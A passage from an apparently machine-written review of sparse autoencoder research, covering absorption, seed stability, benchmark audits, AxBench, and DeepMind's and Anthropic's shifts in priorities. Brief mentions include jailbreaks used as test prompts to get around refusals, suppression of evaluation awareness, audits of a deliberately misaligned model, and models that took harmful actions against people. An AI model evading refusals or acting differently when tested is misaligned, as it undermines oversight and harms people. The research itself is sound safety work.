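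The SAE still uses a general latent for other words that start with S, so the encoder learns to switch it off for "short". This works only because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If the two features were independent, "short" would sometimes appear alone, and the merged latent would reconstruct it incorrectly. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another.

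They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates, so it probably undercounts absorption. The rates come from a single task, naming first letters, and may differ for other concepts. Because of absorption, a latent that seems to track deception, for example, could miss some cases without anyone noticing.

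The TopK rule can also stop a latent from firing. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same latents still fired in SAEs for GPT-2. The share of rare latents that still fired fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as *k* rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Many rare latents barely make the top *k*, so a small change in wording can push them out. Some rare latents may legitimately track wording, but that would not explain why the share depends on *k*.

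### Are latents canonical units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates something already there.

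In a comparison of two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close match in the smaller one. Adding these latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. The same pattern held for larger pairs, up to 12,288 latents.

A larger dictionary may be more complete but less atomic. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six latents could have one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two. An SAE with nine latents could have one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but its "blue square" latent combines two more basic units, a color and a shape.

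Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

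The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, which leaves a large part of many latents unexplained. A model could also have a genuine direction for Einstein that happens to lie near its directions for scientists and Germans, and analyzing the dictionary alone cannot rule this out. The finding that small SAEs are incomplete is therefore better supported than the finding that large ones are not atomic.

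### Do the same latents appear twice?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs trained on the same data learn the same latents. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

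Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small research model, from different random seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Some of these latents had clear meanings, so a single training run misses interpretable latents that another would find.

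The result depends on how researchers train the SAE. Larger dictionaries reduced overlap, and longer training increased it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that older penalty on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Their matching rule was looser, since it compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same one. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

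Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents fire less often. The unstable latents' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs divide the same subspace differently. That subspace spans roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so identifying it reveals little about which directions within it the model uses.

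### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, automated labeling still produced plausible descriptions of the latents. One likely reason, as with the probes on random copies of BERT, is that structure in the text survives random layers. A plausible label is therefore not evidence that the latent reflects something the model learned.

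*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The researchers drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%.

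When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type of SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs well without finding the right directions. The team expects real activations to be harder because their features are correlated. But the artificial data are harder in one respect, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than any setting the team used on real models.

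For real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions that were partly random. The best partly random versions came close on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), on detecting a concept from a single latent (0.69 compared with 0.72) and on editing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 compared with 0.72). No single version achieved all of these scores, as the averages for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B show:

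| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions held near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The requirement that directions stay near a random start is also looser than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with some other direction that training favors. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, the scores for detection and editing fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tests, and in all 30 on variance explained.

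The editing test is also weak at some layers. On Llama 3 8B, an SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.49, compared with 0.53 for a trained one. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an SAE that changes nothing can score about 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

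Chanin (2026) supports that reading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, he audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, and found that two of the tests should not be used. Both delete the latents most associated with a concept and measure the effect on linear probes. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. This weakens one result in favor of Deng's dense channel, which improved scores on one of these two tests.

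Chanin also trained four similar variants of one SAE design, three times each, and checked which scores reliably distinguished the variants. Only 7 of 34 did, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

Scores on the single-latent detection test vary so much between runs on the same SAE that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 before the gap means much. Korznikov's trained and partly random SAEs differed by 0.03 on that test, so the near-tie may show that the test is too noisy to detect what training adds. The most reliable test in the audit was another version of concept detection, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

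## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods, and why did DeepMind step back from them?

Because nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers can test an SAE by checking whether it outperforms a simpler method, called a baseline, on a practical task. In several such comparisons in early 2025, SAEs did not outperform the baselines, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team then cut back its SAE research.

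### Detecting and steering

Most of the comparisons test either concept detection or steering. Concept detection means using a model's activations to tell whether a text contains a concept. Steering means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. It replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α is the chosen strength.

Researchers who have labeled examples can find a suitable direction cheaply. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it:

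v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

A linear probe usually learns its direction by logistic regression, which adjusts a list of weights, w, and an offset, b, so that the following probability is high for texts with the concept and low for the rest:

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

An SAE latent's value can serve as a detector, and its decoder direction can serve as a steering vector. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) set a latent to a fixed value α, decode, and add back the SAE's reconstruction error. The result equals h + (α − z)d, where h is the original activation, z is the latent's original value, and d is its decoder direction. Steering with an SAE is therefore ordinary steering along a direction that the SAE learned without labels.

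### The AxBench results

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wu and Geiger, both on the team, had also written the defense of DAS. The team took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents and had a language model write texts with and without each concept.

In the steering test, the model responded to ordinary instructions while a method pushed it toward a concept. A judge model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency (f), for following the instruction (i) and for including the concept (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3/(1/f + 1/i + 1/c), or 0 if any rating is 0. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent and helpful response that never mentions the concept gets 0.

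The detection scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
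| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting means asking a model in words to include a concept (steering) or to say whether a text contains it (detection). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Prompting was best at steering by a wide margin, difference-in-means was narrowly best at detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either.

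Much of the SAEs' weakness at detection came from the labels on their latents. Using labeled texts to choose a latent, instead of relying on its published label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The same change did not improve steering.

The linear probe shows that a direction can be excellent for detection but nearly useless for steering. Training chooses a classifier's weights to separate the two groups as well as possible, partly by canceling out unrelated variation, so the weights need not point along the concept itself. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2014 neuroimaging study by Haufe and colleagues for this point, which is also why they treat an SAE's decoder directions, not its encoder directions, as its features.

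Gurgurov and colleagues later got a similar result when they steered Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language, using difference-in-means on either the raw activations or SAE latents. The raw version scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that the two versions used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone.

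### A rebuttal on the same benchmark

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because it steered with poorly chosen and poorly labeled latents. They took new labels from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each latent fired in each post from eleven of the site's forums, then matched latents to tags using a version of the F1 score, which is high only if a latent fires on most posts with the tag and on few without it.

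Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts and latents that failed a test that predicts how well a latent will steer. They kept only the best 50 of the remaining pairs of latent and tag. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, trying 20 values on 20 instructions. By their account, *AxBench* had used one strength for all latents.

With these changes, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* and matched it on several forums. Prompting was still better. When the pair steered with 100 random latents and their published labels instead, they got roughly the original poor result. The improvement also appeared on a layer and four forums they had not used to tune the procedure.

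This is good evidence that some latents steer well, but it does not show that SAEs have caught up with fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench* and did not rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Their concepts were limited to tags that some latent matched, while LoRA was tested on whatever concepts *AxBench* assigned. The new concepts also seem easier, since prompting scored higher on them too, so LoRA might have gained as much.

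The procedure also requires labels, so it loses the main attraction of SAEs, which is that they don't need any. Anyone with thousands of tagged posts could use those posts to compute a difference-in-means direction or fine-tune the model, without first training an SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen see SAE steering as useful in research for checking labels, but they do not recommend it for products and call it "controlled damage" to the model. If turning up a "baseball" latent makes the model write about baseball, the label is not merely an accident of one dataset, as the labels in the BERT study were.

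### Do SAEs help when the data are poor?

*AxBench* gave its detectors clean, balanced examples, which suit a linear probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that might favor SAEs. A probe on raw activations has thousands of weights and can fit chance patterns in the training data, especially when there are few examples or many wrong labels. If SAE latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to overfit in this way.

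The team collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two answers and ran logistic regression on those. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations.

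They then made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024.
- **Class imbalance:** one answer made up as little as 5% of the examples.
- **Label noise:** the team flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Distribution shift:** the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Only eight datasets covered this condition.

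Averaged over the datasets, logistic regression on raw activations beat the SAE probes in all four.

An average could hide datasets where an SAE is the right choice, so the team also simulated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes should help the practitioner if the SAE's successes are real and predictable. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than without the SAE option. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful gain with scarce or imbalanced data either. Validation data are misleading under label noise and distribution shift, so the team compared single probes directly in those settings.

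A latent that detected the phrase "living room" failed under distribution shift. Its AUC fell from 0.99 on English sentences to 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Karne later measured the same weakness across English, Russian and Serbian.

### Gains that shrank against better baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024. The Anthropic study used one dataset, on biology-related misuse, and took each latent's highest value in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni's team used the highest values on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%.

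But those baselines used only one token, while the SAE probes used the whole text. Bricken's baseline also used the whole text, taking the highest value of each coordinate of the activation across tokens. This works poorly, probably because single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Kantamneni's team built a fairer baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, averages the activations using those weights, and measures the result along a direction. When practitioners could choose between last-token and whole-text versions of both kinds of probe, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

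Simpler methods also matched SAEs at finding faults in two datasets. In the first, one SAE latent helped separate human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. Another latent, which fires on ungrammatical text, exposed many wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. The team reached the same conclusions with ordinary logistic regression, although both discoveries had at first seemed to require an SAE.

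The SAE kept some advantages. On the sentences that CoLA had mislabeled, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because nobody had fitted it to the wrong labels. An SAE also splits a probe into separately labeled parts, which logistic regression may mix in its single direction. Kantamneni and colleagues call their study one data point on SAEs and note that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help probes only a little.

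### DeepMind's test and its decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported testing SAEs on one safety-relevant task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The detector had to work on prompts unlike those in its training data. The team had expected SAEs to do well because a probe built from a few meaningful latents should ignore superficial patterns that happen to hold in the training set.

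The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals, and the test set used jailbreaks that the training set did not. The team also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

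A dense linear probe, which uses the whole activation, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts. They did distinctly worse on the new kinds, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

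Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded useful information. Compared with a linear probe on the original activation, one trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUC 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on the new kinds, where the detector had to generalize.

SAEs had little room to win this test because the baseline already scored 0.999. The test also understates their usefulness, because the team had used SAE latents to clean the data, and the cleaner data helped the dense probe too. For instance, the latents helped them notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they are no longer sure even a perfect SAE should win at this task, since harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts.

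The DeepMind team writes that this result alone was not enough to change its plans. The team was also persuaded by the lack of clear successes elsewhere and by negative results on probing by Kantamneni's team, on steering in *AxBench*, and on removing dangerous knowledge from models by Farrell and colleagues. These sources are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind report, also worked on Kantamneni's study, and Conmy worked on both the report and Farrell's study. Only *AxBench* came from a separate group.

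The team gave lower priority to "fundamental SAE research", meaning work to understand and improve SAEs, at least for the short term. It also judged that SAEs and related methods were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

The DeepMind team kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained model behavior, and said they might return to the research if its main problems became more tractable. They did not advise everyone else to abandon SAEs, but they encouraged those still working on them to study what limits SAEs on practical tasks instead of making small improvements in reconstruction and sparsity.

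### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but think SAEs were tested on the wrong kind of task. In detection, steering and knowledge removal, the researcher names a concept in advance and the method acts on it. An SAE can instead find concepts that nobody had thought to name. Their examples are finding what makes people click on a headline and which concepts a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

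They explain the probing results by noting that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This does not fully explain the results, because a representation with less information can be easier to learn from when data are scarce. Kantamneni's team tested this possibility and found no benefit.

The argument for using SAEs for discovery is stronger, because a linear probe cannot look for a concept without labeled examples of it. Smith and colleagues had already listed generating hypotheses and auditing models among the promising uses of SAEs, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. But SAEs should be compared with simpler methods for discovery too, because Kantamneni's team found the fault in the human-versus-ChatGPT dataset without an SAE. They ran a linear probe over millions of tokens of other text and read what activated it most.

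The wider evidence is also mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies up to October 2026 and found that whether SAEs seem useful depends on the goal, the baseline, the labels available and the rest of the procedure. In one study of how Gemma-2-2B judges sentiment, the reported gain was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another.

Their practical advice is close to the DeepMind team's conclusion. They recommend starting with a well-tuned linear probe if you know which concept you want to detect, and trying directions in the raw activations before training an SAE if you want to control a model's output. They consider an SAE more worthwhile when researchers will reuse its latents across many questions or do not yet know what they are looking for.

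### What the laboratories did next

In December 2025 the DeepMind team described a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" of models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Their motivating example was Anthropic's work steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The team still released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models, later that month.

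Anthropic continued to study SAEs and their features in 2026. In the May edition of its *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behavior. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson introduced a variant called turn-averaged SAEs.

Anthropic also developed other ways to find unknown concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. As with an SAE, the training rewards only reconstruction, not true or readable explanations. The team did test the method against baselines, though, and AI agents equipped with it did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, a task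 whose answer the researchers knew but the agents did not.

Anthropic also announced a shift in priorities on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved toward work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

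Lindsey's reasons concern what safety work now requires, and none of them depends on SAEs having failed. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less, and monitoring may have to inspect activations. Claude and other models have taken harmful actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's behavior.
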